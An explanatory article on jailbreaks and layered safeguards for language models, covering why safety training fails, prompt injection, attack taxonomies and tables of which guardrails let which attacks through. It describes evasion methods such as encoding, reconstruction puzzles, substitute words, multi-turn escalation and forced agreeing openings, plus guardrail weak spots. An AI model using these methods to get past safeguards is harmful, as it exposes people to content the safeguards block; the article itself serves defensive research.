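# Which defence layer should catch which jailbreak: matching attack categories to layered safeguards for language models

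## What is a jailbreak, and what layers stand in its way?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make a language model give help that its developer's rules forbid, such as working malware or instructions for making a chemical weapon. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which contain a lot of knowledge that developers don't want the models to share on request. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests and put further safeguards around them. A jailbreaker looks for wording that gets past both the training and the safeguards.

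### Why a trained model still gives way

A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse certain categories of request, mostly by rewarding the answers preferred by human raters or by other models standing in for them. Safety training is the part that teaches refusal. It changes which answers the model tends to give but mostly leaves its underlying knowledge intact.

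Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why this fails, one of which they called competing objectives. The model has learned to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, an attacker might ask for a reply that opens with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers, which is decent evidence that the phrase itself had caused them.

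Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) during pretraining, but its safety training probably contained no requests written that way. The model can therefore read and answer an encoded request without having been trained to refuse it.

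The researchers tried attacks built on these two ideas against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Those models are long out of date, and developers have since trained against most of the tricks of that period. However, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two failure modes. It tests mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

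Wei and colleagues also concluded that safeguards, including those placed around the model, need to be about as sophisticated as the model itself. If the model can decode a message but the filter in front of it cannot, the filter has to classify text it can't interpret.

### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who types into a chat window and cannot access the model's weights or change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

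In a prompt injection attack, a third party places instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys them instead of its user or operator. The user may have made a harmless request, such as asking for a summary. Retrieval poisoning is a related attack that plants harmful instructions or false content in documents that a system will later fetch. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that a language model processes trusted commands and untrusted data in one context window, the single stretch of text it works from, whereas conventional software keeps them apart.

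A defender facing a jailbreak can inspect the hostile prompt and suspend the account that sent it, but in an injection the user's prompt is clean and suspending the account punishes the victim. The literature does not always separate the two. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, lists poisoned retrieval sources among jailbreak techniques, so it is worth checking who the attacker was before comparing two published figures.

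### Where the idea of layers comes from

The usual remedy for an unreliable safeguard is to put another one behind it. This is called defence in depth, a term that goes back to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug successive trench lines so that a breakthrough at the front would not decide the battle. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces how the idea entered engineering in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. Staff at the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, set up multiple "lines of defense". The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in the nuclear field in 1958, about plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

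People now associate the idea with James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which he developed between 1990 and 2000. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes each barrier as a slice whose weaknesses are holes that open and close at random. Harm gets through when the holes in all the slices line up. The model can be hard to apply, even for people familiar with it. Perneger asked 85 people who said they knew it well how it would make health care safer, and only 27 ticked "adding a slice of cheese".

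*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies both ideas to AI safety, and according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and later monitoring. The analogy is imperfect because the holes in Reason's model line up by chance, while a jailbreaker searches for a place where they line up and can try again after every failure. Only measurement can show whether the slices tend to have their holes in the same places.

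### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user pastes a short program into an assistant and asks it to answer the question that the program's functions spell out when joined together. Each line is innocuous on its own, but the assembled question is how to make a dangerous substance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls this a reconstruction attack and reports that red-teamers used it to get past an earlier generation of the company's safeguards.

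The text first reaches preprocessing, which cleans, decodes or rewrites the input before any model judges or answers it. This layer receives the raw text and has no view of the answer or of what the user is after. It can strip odd characters, undo an encoding, paraphrase, or log that it had to do so. The program is ordinary code in ordinary characters, so it goes through unchanged. (Terms differ here too: Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, use "pre-processing" for everything that acts before the model, including classifiers that judge a prompt without altering it.)

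The next layer is the input classifier, a separate model that judges the prompt before the protected model writes anything. It can block the request, log it, or escalate it to a check that uses more compute. In this example, it would have to work out what the program assembles, which a small classifier may well fail to do.

The protected model's own refusal is also a layer. The model receives the whole context, including the system prompt and any fetched documents, but it has no access to the user's other accounts and cannot reliably identify who wrote which passage. It can do little more than decline all or part of the request. In this case it has one advantage, because it must solve the puzzle to answer, but it also has both of the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described.

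A hidden-state monitor can read a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes, instead of the text itself. The most common monitor is a probe, a small and usually linear classifier trained on those numbers. It can escalate a case or stop an answer midway, but it cannot detect anything outside the current context. Once the model has pieced a question together, its activations may well reflect the topic even if no line of the prompt names it. Monitoring them requires access that a company renting its model through an API normally does not have.

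An output classifier or an exchange classifier then checks the answer. An output classifier receives only the answer, so it cannot detect when harmless words stand for something else. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had the model call chemical reagents food flavourings. An exchange classifier receives the prompt and the answer together, in batches as the model writes. Either type can stop the answer partway, but neither can detect harm that only emerges across several conversations.

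*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier design, which paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The input classifier was partly meant to block attempts to evade the output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared that pair with a single exchange classifier. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is roughly half the rate, though the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute. The lower rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, and the two systems protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this matters much. An improvement is plausible given what each classifier receives, but its exact size is less certain.

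Behavioural monitoring looks for patterns across a whole conversation, several sessions or an account, including the actions an agent takes. Because it works from the record of many exchanges, it often acts too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it cannot connect accounts that nothing in the record links. It can flag an account for human review or suspend it. One strange program is weak evidence of an attack, but forty from the same account in an afternoon, each hiding a different question, suggest a deliberate attempt.

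The checks around retrieval and tools operate alongside this sequence. They examine documents before the model reads them and proposed actions before the system carries them out. They can remove a passage, refuse a tool call or hold it until a person approves, but they do not receive a harmful request that the user typed in directly. In the example they have nothing to check, because the user pasted the program. If the assistant had fetched the same file from a public code repository, the input classifier would have received only a polite request to look at the repository, and these checks would have been the first to examine the file.

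Wrongly escalating a request only uses some extra computing time, while wrongly blocking it denies a user a legitimate answer, and much of the design follows from that difference. A layer that only escalates can therefore flag requests more readily than one that blocks them. In the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which then contributes to the decision. When they ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

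### When an attack counts as a success

Wang and colleagues define success against a guardrail as two conditions that must hold together: the guardrail allows the interaction, and the model's answer is harmful. With several guardrails the first condition simply repeats:

success = (layer 1 allows) AND (layer 2 allows) AND … AND (layer *n* allows) AND (the answer is harmful)

Each layer bases its decision on the prompt, the activations, the answer or a mixture of these. The model's own refusal is covered by the last condition, because a refusal is not a harmful answer. An escalated request counts as allowed or blocked depending on how the escalation ends. If behavioural monitoring suspends the account the next morning, the attack has still succeeded, although the suspension prevents the next one.

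The last condition matters because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and it got 74.2% right. When they disguised the questions using two methods of the kind attackers use, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. So an attack can get past every guardrail and still produce nothing useful, though the gap between those two scores suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

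Researchers also set different thresholds for what counts as "harmful". Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response, whatever its quality. Cunningham and colleagues required an answer to satisfy at least half as many grading criteria as one from an unprotected model. An automated judge usually decides whether a response meets the threshold, and Hong and colleagues found that measured success on identical outputs changed when the judge received a different description of the harmful behaviour.

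### Attack success rate, pass rate and false positive rate

The attack success rate and the pass rate are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer with all active safeguards in place. The pass rate, which Wang and colleagues call the "pass guardrail rate", is the share that a single guardrail lets through, whatever the model then does.

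Suppose a system with an input classifier and a safety-trained model faces 100 attack attempts. The classifier blocks 60 and lets 40 through, so its pass rate is 40%. Of those 40, the model refuses 25, gives useless answers to 5 and answers 10 harmfully, so the attack success rate is 10%. Adding an output classifier that stops 6 of the 10 harmful answers lowers the attack success rate to 4%. Without the output classifier, replacing the model with one that hardly ever refuses might raise the rate to 35%. The input classifier's pass rate stays at 40% in both cases, because a pass rate describes one guardrail on one set of attacks. The attack success rate depends on the whole configuration, so it does not apply to a system with a different model or a different set of layers.

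The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard flags. It matters as much as the other two, because a safeguard that blocks everything has a pass rate of zero. A fair comparison therefore starts by setting the safeguards to the same false positive rate. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both systems in their exchange-classifier comparison so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary user conversations.

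False refusals also add up across layers, because a harmless request gets an answer only if every layer that can block it lets it through. Most requests are harmless, as Akinrele and Gowda point out, so even a modest rate of false refusals can make a safeguard unusable. At 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day refuses 10,000 of them. Anthropic's first published system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this refusal rate and a 23% computing overhead limited its use.

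## How are jailbreaks sorted, and which sorting tells a defender where to look?

A defender with several layers needs to group attacks to decide which layer to rely on for each. Researchers have published many taxonomies of attacks, but most group them by something a deployed safeguard cannot observe or does not need to know, such as how the attacker wrote the prompt. Grouping attacks by where evidence of them first appears is more useful for choosing a layer.

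### What the main taxonomies sort by

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which sort attacks by why the model complies. Later taxonomies include both as entries in longer lists.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort by the mechanism that gets a prompt past the safeguards. They have seven families:

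- Impersonation and fiction: the model plays a character, or the request sits inside a story or a supposed research project.
- Privilege escalation: the prompt claims that the user is an administrator or that the model is running in a special mode.
- Persuasion: the user appeals to authority, emotion or urgency, or makes threats.
- Cognitive overload: the prompt contains distracting tasks, a great deal of filler, or a request in pieces for the model to reassemble.
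- Encoding and obfuscation: the request is in code, odd spelling, a rare language or substitute words.
- Goal conflict: the prompt gives the model a second aim that competes with refusing, such as opening its reply with a phrase of agreement.
- Data poisoning: the user fills the conversation with false premises or fake examples of compliance, or escalates a little at a time.

The encoding family corresponds to mismatched generalisation and the goal-conflict family to competing objectives. The name "data poisoning" is misleading, because it covers what a user types into the conversation, not retrieval poisoning. In the longer version of the same paper, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2025) count 50 techniques within the seven families.

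The researchers drew the families partly from earlier literature and partly from a red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included extracting a hidden word and eliciting biased statements. Of the 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, 185 (13.6%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked. These rates measure how one small model responded, so they are of little use for judging which safeguard would have caught the attempts.

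In their survey of prompt security, Hong and colleagues sort attacks first by the attacker's access and then by technique. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read answers, while in a white-box attack they have the model's weights and internal computations. Hong and colleagues also propose machine-readable threat-model profiles for the attacker and the defender. The attacker's profile covers their goal, knowledge, capabilities, budget, need for stealth and pattern of interaction (one message, several, or instructions planted in other material). The defender's profile covers their goal, the safeguard's position, what they know about the attack, whether the safeguard adapts, and the resources available. The interaction pattern is probably the most useful field for choosing a layer, because it narrows which text the defender has to inspect.

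In their guardrail tests, Wang and colleagues use five groups:

- Manual attacks are prompts that people write by hand.
- Optimisation-based attacks come from a search algorithm that keeps adjusting the prompt.
- Generation-based attacks come from another language model.
- Implicit attacks disguise the request by splitting, translating, encoding or rewording it.
- Multi-turn attacks spread it over a dialogue.

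These groups are still used, for example in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which concerns guardrails for encrypted inference. But they mix three criteria. "Manual", "optimisation-based" and "generation-based" describe how the prompt was produced, "implicit" describes what it looks like, and "multi-turn" describes how many messages the attack takes. A six-message encoded attack written by a language model therefore belongs to three groups.

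### Why the method or the harm does not pick a layer

Jailbreak prompts made in the same way can look very different. GCG and AutoDAN are both optimisation-based, but GCG appends a string of near-gibberish to the request, while AutoDAN evolves readable prompts. Wang and colleagues tested both against a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts and all of the AutoDAN prompts.

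Detection rates also vary within the generation-based group. Prompt Guard, a small input classifier from Meta, let through 94% of the prompts from an attack called TAP and none of those from LLM-Fuzzer. TAP has a language model write and refine its prompts, while LLM-Fuzzer mutates templates that people wrote. Prompt Guard also stopped all 1,000 manual prompts in the test. The most likely explanation is that it detects the old human templates, even after a program has altered them.

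A safeguard receives only the finished prompt. An attacker can search for a suffix on a model they run themselves and then use it on somebody else's, and the text doesn't show where it came from. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack taxonomies and benchmarks, therefore classifies GCG separately from the prompts it produces, which may be obfuscation, jailbreaks or prompt injections. Sorokoletova and colleagues similarly treat automated generation as a separate dimension that applies across their seven families.

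Sorting jailbreaks by the harm sought helps a defender decide how strict to be, but not where to look. A request for nerve agent instructions warrants more checking than a request for a rude poem. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) sorts this way, mapping prompts to classes of cyber-attack, such as phishing and denial of service, by having several models vote. A request for a phishing email can arrive in plain English, in Base64 or in harmless-looking parts over ten messages, and the evidence appears at a different layer each time. Giarrusso and colleagues note that the harm in multi-turn attacks often becomes explicit only near the end, so a harm label is of little help in spotting the steps that lead there.

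Sorting by mechanism comes closer to what a defender needs, but a single family can still require several different safeguards. The encoding family of Giarrusso and colleagues contains both look-alike characters and paraphrase in ordinary words. Preprocessing can restore the original characters, but the paraphrase contains nothing unusual for it to correct. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, has a similarly mixed category for language and symbol obfuscation, which includes encodings, rare languages, pictures made of characters, and GCG-style suffixes. A decoder would help with the encodings and a translator with the rare languages, but neither would help much with the suffixes.

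Mechanism taxonomies have other uses. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) requires a fixed procedure for assigning each attack to a mechanism, so that results from successive releases are comparable. Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy helps a detector. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. It recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy in its prompt and 78.0% with it. The test set contained no harmless conversations, though, so some of the gain could come from GPT-5 being more likely to flag any conversation.

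GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, it found only 26% of the families that human annotators had marked. A system that routed each live message to a safeguard by identifying its technique would therefore misdirect many attacks. It is safer to decide in advance which safeguard should catch which technique, and to run every layer on all traffic.

### Where the evidence first appears

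*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to sorting attacks by what a defender can observe. It distinguishes attacks that rely on visibly manipulating the text's structure from attacks that read as coherent prose and work by changing how the model interprets it. Its defence has a branch for each. One branch turns the request into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and checks whether anything important is missing. The other judges the meaning of the original prompt. *DoubtProbe* covers only text that the user types, not retrieved documents or tools, so a full system needs more than these two categories.

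It helps to define "having the evidence" exactly. Write *v*(*x*) for everything that a layer receives from an interaction *x*. Suppose a harmful interaction *a* and a harmless interaction *b* look identical to the layer. Then:

if *v*(*a*) = *v*(*b*), then P(layer flags *a*) = P(layer flags *b*)

A layer can distinguish an attack from similar harmless traffic only if the information it receives about the two differs. When it doesn't, better training can't help, and the layer can catch more of these attacks only by flagging more of the similar harmless requests. Yin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own design. If two different requests produce the same summary, no method can reliably reconstruct their differences from it.

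With that definition, the evidence of an attack can first appear in six places.

The surface of the text is usually the easiest part to inspect, because a simple program can find the traces left by encodings, odd spacing, look-alike characters and gibberish suffixes. These traces are evidence of disguise rather than harm, since programmers paste Base64 into chatbots for ordinary reasons. A surface check is therefore better used to decode or escalate a message than to block it.

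Other attacks can be recognised from the meaning of a single message. A role-play prompt or a false claim of permission may contain only normal characters, so a defence layer has to interpret what the message asks for. Plain harmful requests also belong in this category.

Sometimes the evidence of a jailbreak appears only across several messages. Wang and colleagues describe Crescendo, which starts with a harmless question and gradually steers the conversation towards a harmful topic, and other attacks that split a request into innocuous sub-questions. A classifier that judges each message alone may miss these attacks. A good way to examine this is to vary how much of the conversation a guardrail receives. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports such a test, which ran the same guardrails twice on multi-turn attacks, once with only the current message and once with the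 whole conversation.

A defender can recognise some attacks only from the model's answer. In a reconstruction attack, for example, the prompt is a puzzle whose solution is the forbidden question, but a defender can check the resulting answer directly.

Attacks in a fifth group depend on the source of the text. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from a user but a hostile one when it comes from a web page. A classifier that receives the text without a record of who wrote it cannot tell the two apart.

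Finally, the evidence of a jailbreak may be in an agent's actions. An agent can send a file to the wrong person and reply "Done", which is harmless as text. Hong and colleagues point out that output checks cannot undo a tool action after the system has carried it out, so a check has to examine the proposed action before it runs. They also note that models can behave less safely when filling in the arguments of a tool call than when replying in chat.

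The case for separating source and actions relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Yin and colleagues exclude both, and Hong and colleagues test only single-turn text attacks.

Hidden-state monitors do not need a separate category in this sorting. They use activations that the model produces while processing the same text, so they mostly change how early a defender can assess the text's meaning and how much compute that takes.

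### A rule for assigning layers

The sorting suggests that the primary layer for an attack should be the one that uses the fewest resources among those that receive the evidence needed to detect it, and that the backup should be a layer that receives different evidence. This rule is an inference, not a published standard, and it only tells a defender which layer to test first.

To support the first half, we can start by ruling out layers that lack the evidence, since they can catch the attack only by also flagging harmless requests they can't distinguish from it. Among the rest, overhead such as computing, delay and false refusals matters because the layer will run on all traffic, most of it harmless. Wang and colleagues found that the same detection model adds more delay when it checks answers than when it checks prompts, because it has to wait for the answer. Delay also depends on the model.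 GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before giving its verdict, was one of the slowest guardrails they tested even when it checked only prompts.

The second half follows because an attack must get past every layer. Suppose the primary and backup layers each let through 20% of a set of attacks. If their failures are independent, 4% get past both. If the same disguise defeats both, 20% still get through and the backup adds nothing. Layers that rely on the same evidence are more likely to miss the same attacks.

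Applied to four common categories, the rule gives these assignments:

| Attack | Where evidence first appears | Primary layer | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Surface of the text | Preprocessing that decodes the text for the input classifier | Output classifier on the answer |
| Role-play | Meaning of one message | Input classifier | Exchange classifier, which also has the answer |
| Multi-turn | Across messages | Behavioural monitoring of the whole conversation | Exchange classifier on the latest answer |
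| Retrieval poisoning | Source of the text | Check on the document before the model reads it | Check on proposed actions |

However, a layer that uses little compute can have the evidence and still use it badly. For example, GCG suffixes are visibly strange, yet the perplexity filter let through 62% of them at the threshold that Wang and colleagues chose. When that happens, the defender should recalibrate the layer or move to the one that uses the next least compute and has the evidence. Wei and colleagues' warning about filters less capable than the model also applies here.

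A more serious objection is that attackers adapt. If preprocessing becomes good at removing encodings, an attacker can switch to metaphor, which has to be detected from the request's meaning rather than its surface text. The assignment for encoded requests is still correct, but the attack now belongs in a different row. Attackers can also hide the evidence the backup layer relies on, for instance by asking for the answer in code. Defenders therefore need to revisit the assignments whenever the attacks change.

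### What to do with mixed attacks

Real attacks often combine techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of their conversations several labels, and the 1,364 conversations have 2,296 entries across the seven families. Combining techniques did not clearly make the students' attacks stronger. The most effective pair was telling the model how to begin its answer and mixing legitimate aims with harmful ones, which worked in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). Combined attacks that told the model how to begin succeeded 31.1% of the time overall, so adding the second technique had no visible benefit.

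An attack can combine role-play, encoding and several turns. For example, a user might spend three messages building a story about a chemist, then send a fourth, partly in Base64, that asks the character to continue. If the encoded part contains a complete forbidden request, the rule works unchanged, because preprocessing can decode the request and the input classifier can block it without using the story.

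If the encoded part only refers back to a step that the character left out earlier, the decoded message is harmless by itself. Only a layer that reads the whole conversation has enough context to recognise the attack, and it needs the decoded text to do so. A defender who had tested the decoder on encoded requests and the conversation monitor on plain-text dialogues might think both parts were covered, but the attack would still get through if the decoder passed its output only to the input classifier.

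For a mixture, "the evidence" in the rule has to mean all the evidence needed to recognise the attack. The primary layer is the one that uses the least compute among those that have all of it, and the defender must also record what earlier layers have to do first. In this example, the conversation monitor is primary and depends on the decoder. The exchange classifier is the backup, and it also needs the decoder if the character replies in code.

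Existing taxonomies classify hybrid attacks in three ways. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism. This is simple, but it would put the chemist story under a single heading and hide the dependence between layers. *JailBound* (2026) gives hybrid attacks their own category. This records that they exist, but the attacks in such a category may share nothing that would indicate which layer should catch them. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* also has a hybrid category, with a single entry compared with 79 for obfuscation and evasion. Giarrusso and colleagues instead allow several labels per attack, as do Hong and colleagues, who break attacks into basic units that can overlap.

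A jailbreak that combines techniques is best given several labels, with each technique listed under the place where its evidence appears. The combination should also have its own entry, which counts as covered only after someone has tested the combination itself.

Testing every combination of individual techniques would be impractical, because 50 techniques make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Sorting attacks by six places where evidence of an attack can appear leaves only 15 pairs and 20 triples. Each of these combinations still covers many attacks and needs more than one test prompt, but a defender can work through all 35.

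## When guardrails are tested category by category, which catch what?

A guardrail can receive the evidence of an attack and still miss it, so a defender has to check any assignment of layers against test results. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues published results for thirteen guardrail configurations and nine attacks. They also attacked the model without a guardrail, so readers can calculate how much each guardrail added.

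### The attacks and the guardrails

The protected models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023 with weaker safety training. Both are now old, so the differences between attacks and between guardrails are more informative than the absolute rates. GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

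The manual attack (IJP in the table below) consists of 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people shared online. GCG, AutoDAN, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer are the automated attacks described earlier. DrAttack splits a harmful request into parts for the model to reassemble. MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful requests in Bengali. ActorAttack uses 600 multi-turn attacks prepared in advance. X-Teaming uses language-model agents to plan a conversation and revise it as the model responds.

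Three of the guardrails appeared earlier: the perplexity filter, Prompt Guard (Meta's small classifier) and GuardReasoner (which reasons before giving a verdict). The others work as follows:

- SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters at random, which tends to break fragile suffixes.
- Llama Guard is a Llama 2 model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise categories of harmful text.
- GradSafe checks whether a prompt produces gradients (the weight changes that training on it would cause) typical of unsafe prompts.
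- GradientCuff measures how the protected model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly.
- SelfDefend has a second model check the prompt while the first one answers. Its "direct" version looks for a harmful request, and its "intent" version first works out what the user wants.
- WildGuard is an open moderation model that recognises harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals.

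Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner once on prompts and once on answers. The table gives their results for Llama-3 in percent, with the attack success rate before the slash and the pass rate after it. Guardrails that check answers have a single number because their two rates are identical.

| Guardrail | IJP | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | DrAttack | MultiJail | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
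|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 49 | 10 | 4.4 | 22.7 | 91 |
| Perplexity filter | 7.8 / 100 | 10 / 62 | 2 / 100 | 14 / 100 | 48 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 4.4 / 100 | 22.7 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| SmoothLLM | 11.5 / 26 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 11 | 14 / 17 | 50 / 81 | 15 / 66 | 3.2 / 58 | 89.3 / 89 | 85 / 91 |
| Llama Guard (prompts) | 6.2 / 56 | 10 / 39 | 2 / 48 | 14 / 46 | 45 / 68 | 10 / 84 | 4.4 / 95 | 22.0 / 97 | 91 / 100 |
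| Llama Guard (answers) | 6.1 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 39 | 9 | 4.1 | 22.3 | 96 |
| GradSafe | 7.7 / 60 | 13 / 77 | 1 / 4 | 7 / 58 | 45 / 58 | 10 / 42 | 4.4 / 92 | 18.8 / 86 | 95 / 99 |
| GradientCuff | 1.6 / 6 | 8 / 14 | 0 / 2 | 7 / 9 | 36 / 48 | 3 / 13 | 1.6 / 15 | 11.8 / 65 | 64 / 71 |
| SelfDefend (direct) | 2.0 / 27 | 3 / 8 | 1 / 12 | 8 / 18 | 9 / 14 | 7 / 59 | 3.8 / 75 | 13.3 / 70 | 97 / 99 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 2.2 / 29 | 3 / 7 | 1 / 13 | 12 / 18 | 3 / 13 | 1 / 13 | 3.2 / 58 | 15.2 / 77 | 94 / 97 |
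| WildGuard (prompts) | 0.4 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 50 | 4.4 / 80 | 15.0 / 76 | 96 / 98 |
| WildGuard (answers) | 2.0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3.5 | 14.8 | 95 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 2 / 42 | 17 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 94 | 4.4 / 100 | 22.5 / 99.5 | 91 / 100 |
| GuardReasoner (prompts) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 7 | 1 / 2 | 8 / 36 | 2.9 / 35 | 14.3 / 74 | 92 / 96 |
| GuardReasoner (answers) | 2.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 95 |

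### How to read the numbers

Each success rate needs comparing with the no-guardrail rate in the top row, because a low rate may come entirely from the model's own refusals. In the Bengali column, WildGuard let through 80% of the prompts and Prompt Guard let through all of them, yet only 4.4% of attacks succeeded with either in place, the same rate as with no guardrail. The model was already giving a safe or useless answer to more than 95% of these requests.

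A guardrail can also block many attacks without preventing much harm. Llama Guard blocked 61 of the 100 GCG prompts when it checked prompts, but successful attacks only fell from 13 to 10 because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. *HE-Guardrail* reports that JBShield, a detector that uses the model's activations, blocked an average of 23% of attacks across six families without lowering the success rate for any of them.

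Pass rates are comparable only between guardrails at the same point in the system. An input guardrail fails whenever it lets an attack prompt through, but an output guardrail fails only when it lets a harmful answer through, so every refusal by the model lowers the output guardrail's pass rate. WildGuard's pass rate on the Bengali prompts is 80% when it checks prompts and 3.5% when it checks answers, but the attack success rates are 4.4% and 3.5%, a difference of about three attacks out of 315.

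This also affects the rankings. Wang and colleagues single out GuardReasoner when it checks answers, because its average pass rate of 14.1% was the lowest in the test. When it checks prompts, its average pass rate was 28.0%, but its average attack success rate was slightly lower (13.5% against 14.1%).

Six of the nine columns are based on the same 100 harmful instructions, so a difference of two or three percentage points means little. Even zero successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3%. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming adapt as they run, so each guardrail faced different prompts from them. That may be why TAP succeeded slightly more often against Prompt Guard (17%) than against no guardrail (13%).

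### What the guardrails caught

The guardrails did best against familiar templates. LLM-Fuzzer's mutated templates succeeded 49% of the time against the unguarded model. Screening prompts with WildGuard or Prompt Guard reduced this to zero, and screening them with GuardReasoner reduced it to 1%. The same three guardrails stopped nearly all the manual prompts.

The perplexity filter blocked nothing except some of the GCG prompts. SmoothLLM did well on GCG but not on most of the rest.

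Attacks that reword or rearrange the request were harder to stop. Prompt Guard had almost no effect on TAP, whereas WildGuard and GuardReasoner, when applied to prompts, cut TAP's success rate from 13% to 3%. WildGuard blocked half of the DrAttack prompts, but DrAttack's success rate only fell from 10% to 8%. SelfDefend's intent version cut that rate to 1%, compared with 7% for the direct version. This fits the idea that a guardrail has to detect the meaning of the assembled request, although the two versions differ by only six attacks.

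None of the guardrails stopped most X-Teaming attacks. GradientCuff did best, but 64% of attacks still succeeded, and 93% did on Vicuna. GradientCuff relies on the protected model's own tendency to refuse, so it plausibly works less well on a model that refuses less. The three guardrails that check answers also receive the conversation history, but 95% or 96% of attacks still succeeded against them.

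The number of turns alone does not explain this, because X-Teaming also rewrites its prompts after a failure, while the prepared attacks in ActorAttack do not. Applying GuardReasoner to answers cut ActorAttack's success rate from 22.7% to 10.7%, so these guardrails can catch some multi-turn attacks.

X-Teaming also raises the averages considerably. GuardReasoner on prompts has the best average, at 13.5% compared with 23.7% for the unguarded model. Without X-Teaming, these averages fall to under 4% and about 15%, so the guardrail did much better against the other attacks than it did overall.

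SmoothLLM has the worst average attack success rate, at 30.3%, mostly because of ActorAttack, which succeeded 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM and 22.7% without it. On the other eight attacks, SmoothLLM averaged about 23%, close to the unguarded model's 24%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM did poorly because it mainly works against suffix attacks, but if it had only failed to detect ActorAttack, the rate would have stayed near 22.7%. SmoothLLM's changes to the text must have affected either the model's answers or the way the judge scored them.

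### Whether newer tests agree

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested their own guardrail and three existing ones on more than 1,400 attack prompts. Their system compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks, then with summaries of published attack strategies. If the prompt passes, the system compares the model's answer with known harmful answers. The protected models, ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were again old and weak.

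The table below gives the percentage of attacks that each guardrail detected in either the prompt or the answer. Prompt Guard checks only prompts. The last five rows are for Vicuna-7B.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
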